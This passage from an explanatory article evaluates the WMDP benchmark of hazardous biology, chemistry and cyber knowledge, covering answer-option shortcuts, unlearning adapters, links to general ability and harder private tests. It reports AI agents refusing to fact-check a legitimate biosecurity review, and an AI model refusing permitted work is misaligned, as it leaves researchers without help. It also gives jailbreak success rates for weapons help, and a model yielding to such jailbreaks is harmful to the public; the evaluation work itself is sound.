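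Both companies therefore judge a model against its competitors. Li and colleagues had instead suggested examining a model more closely if it scored above a fixed threshold. A relative standard is easier to defend for a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if people can already download another with as much hazardous knowledge. But the standard rises with every release, so a series of models could each pass with only slightly more hazardous knowledge than the last, even if the total increase was large.

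Meta's figures are also hard to compare with GPT-4's 2024 score of 55.3% in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues took the letter with the highest probability immediately after the question as the model's answer. Meta had CWM reason before answering and allowed it up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Some of the difference between the scores may come from this extra reasoning.

Researchers also still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add small components called adapters to a model without changing its original weights. The adapters push the model's internal activity on unwanted texts away from the pattern that would produce the original answers, and barely change its activity on other texts. They report that this works better than existing methods on WMDP and on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious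 authors. Removing the adapters restores the original model, so a model with a low score may still contain the knowledge.

### Right answers without the question

A model can also score well on WMDP for reasons other than knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford gave three language models the four answer options for each of the 1,273 biology questions, without the question itself. The models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. All three were right on the same 405 questions (32%). If they had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 (1,273 × 0.25³).

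The length of an option is one clue to whether it is correct. The researchers found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which suggests that the question writers tended to make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones. The usual baseline of 25% is therefore too low for a model that has learned that test writers do this.

The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each answer option to the model separately. The testing program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length and takes the most probable as the model's choice. This version leaves out 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those that include "all of the above".

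They then tried these versions on several 6.9-billion-parameter models that they had trained from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents about dual-use biology, using 6,178 keywords that a language model had extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology collection. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, which was 8% to 9% of all documents. The weak filter was the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

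| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 asked without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The standard score can overstate how much a model knows. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9%, but it did no better than chance when it could not compare the options. The unfiltered model's 52.8% is only seven points above the score from always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology.

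The 405 questions still test knowledge to some extent. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, and removing virology papers should not make a model worse at spotting the longest option. A model that knows the subject can often recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The remaining score of 49.1% suggests that clues in the wording also help a great deal.

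Shortcuts matter less for models with high scores. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology overall, so even if it answered all 405 of the easily guessed questions correctly, it must have got about 74% of the others right. Shortcuts also push scores up, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm about a model with little hazardous knowledge than to make a model with a lot of it look safe. Low scores are therefore still more informative than high ones, but shortcuts make WMDP a poor tool for judging how much knowledge remains after filtering or unlearning.

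### Hazardous knowledge or general ability

The first scores had already suggested that WMDP might mainly measure how capable a model is overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in safety benchmarks generally. Its team was based at the Center for AI Safety and included several of WMDP's authors.

They first gave each model a single score for general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most from model to model. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by general ability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

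They used Spearman's correlation for this, since it depends only on rank. If *n* models are ranked without ties and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The four unaltered models that Li and colleagues tested on the current version give a small example. From lowest to highest score on the general exam MMLU, they are Zephyr-7B, Mixtral, Yi-34B and GPT-4. They rank in the same order on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so the rank correlation is 1. In cybersecurity, Mixtral (52.0%) scores above Yi-34B (49.7%). Each moves by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

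Ren and colleagues defined every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. On tests of hazardous knowledge, models that knew more therefore received lower scores. Scores for weapons-related knowledge correlated negatively with general ability, which means that the more capable models of 2024 tended to know more about dangerous subjects.

The WMDP score therefore often adds little to what a developer already knows from ordinary tests, because a model that is better at everything should also score higher on WMDP. This does not make the benchmark invalid, since a more capable model may be more useful to an attacker.

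The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a useful later check on WMDP because their general ability hardly changed. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for the strongly filtered model and 57.9% for the weakly filtered one. On WMDP biology, the filtered models scored 12 to 13 points lower than the unfiltered model. WMDP can therefore detect a difference in specific knowledge between models of similar general ability. The difference was easier to detect in this experiment, though, because the researchers took their filter keywords from papers collected for WMDP. A filter aimed at other dangerous subjects might have had little effect on the score.

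### From test scores to real-world risk

Even a perfect measurement of a model's knowledge would not measure risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that Turner wrote after about 15 years in and around biodefence. The review draws on hundreds of papers and mostly covers what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

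Estimating the risk of a biological attack requires much more than a WMDP score. One would also need to know several things that a multiple-choice test does not measure: how many people might attempt an attack, whether the model would help them, whether they could do the laboratory work and whether anyone would stop them.

Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in a draft of his review, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, and he finished the checking himself. He could not have predicted this from a WMDP score, which measures what a model knows and not whether it will discuss a subject. The refusals also show that safeguards can obstruct legitimate researchers.

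Li and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2024. They wrote that multiple-choice questions could miss hazards that appear only in tests of a whole task, and that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". To reduce the effect of memorisation, they proposed writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended, or questions whose answers are hard to find by searching. Neither remedy would remove the shortcuts that *Deep Ignorance* found in the wording of the options, a weakness that Li and colleagues did not list among the benchmark's limitations.

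*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of advanced models, notes that current tests of biology and chemistry knowledge leave out, for example, AI systems that automate experiments and language models that operate specialised biological software. It adds that models improve so quickly that a judgement based on a fixed threshold could be obsolete within months. An old WMDP score is still a correct record of how a model answered, but it may be a poor guide to what the same model can do when connected to better tools.

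### Harder tests and comparisons with experts

Rising scores create a more basic problem, saturation, where the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Biology had the least room for improvement from the start, because GPT-4 missed only about 227 of the 1,273 questions in 2024. Cybersecurity had more room, since the best of the four models in Meta's comparison still missed nearly 30% of the questions.

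Developers have begun to rely on newer, harder tests. Reflection assessed Beam's biological knowledge with four other tests and used WMDP only for chemistry. Meta kept WMDP for biology and chemistry but added private tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT).

Reflection ran the VCT and MBCT with a stricter scoring rule than WMDP's. Each MBCT question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others, so picking the longest option is no longer enough. A random choice among all possible combinations would be right once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 times with ten.

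The rule also makes scores look low. If a model judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a five-statement question entirely right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A score of 50% on such a test may therefore indicate much more knowledge than 50% on WMDP.

Comparison with human experts makes these scores easier to interpret. SecureBio had expert biologists answer MBCT questions matched to their specialities and reports that 33% is above the experts' median. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open models on the 200 text-only questions. Beam scored 48.5%, and the others ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, so all 13 scored above the experts' median. Li and colleagues published no human scores for WMDP, so it is harder to judge whether a score of 60% or 80% on that benchmark is remarkable.

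Reflection says that MBCT scores do not establish whether a model could complete a laboratory procedure or improve a user's laboratory results. Reflection also used a test called World-Class Biology, in which models write their own answers to research problems. This format removes the clues that answer options provide and is closer to the open-ended tests that Li and colleagues recommended. But three other language models grade the answers, so the score also depends on how accurately those models grade.

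### What secrecy gains and costs

WMDP's questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so any model trained since then may have seen them. *Deep Ignorance* took this into account when it tested three models for shortcuts, or ways to choose the right option without seeing the question. One of the models, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the release. It did best, choosing correctly 54.7% of the time, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the shortcuts.

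Private tests reduce this risk. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, publishes results for each model on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* website but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Private tests can also include more sensitive questions, and some of Meta's private biology tests correspond directly to work on harmful agents.

Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests estimate how often a jailbreak gets a model to help with a weapon, whereas WMDP measures what the model knows. In November 2026, a single attempt at the biological test had a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.971²⁴). How much the attacker then gained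 would depend partly on what the model knew, so tests of safeguards do not replace tests of knowledge.

If a test's owner publishes results but hides the questions, people can still compare models from different companies, which is one of WMDP's main benefits. But outsiders need the owner's help to test their own models, and they have to trust that the questions are sound. *Deep Ignorance* could identify the 405 easily guessed questions because the whole benchmark was public. If a private test had the same flaw, only its owner and the people given access could notice it.
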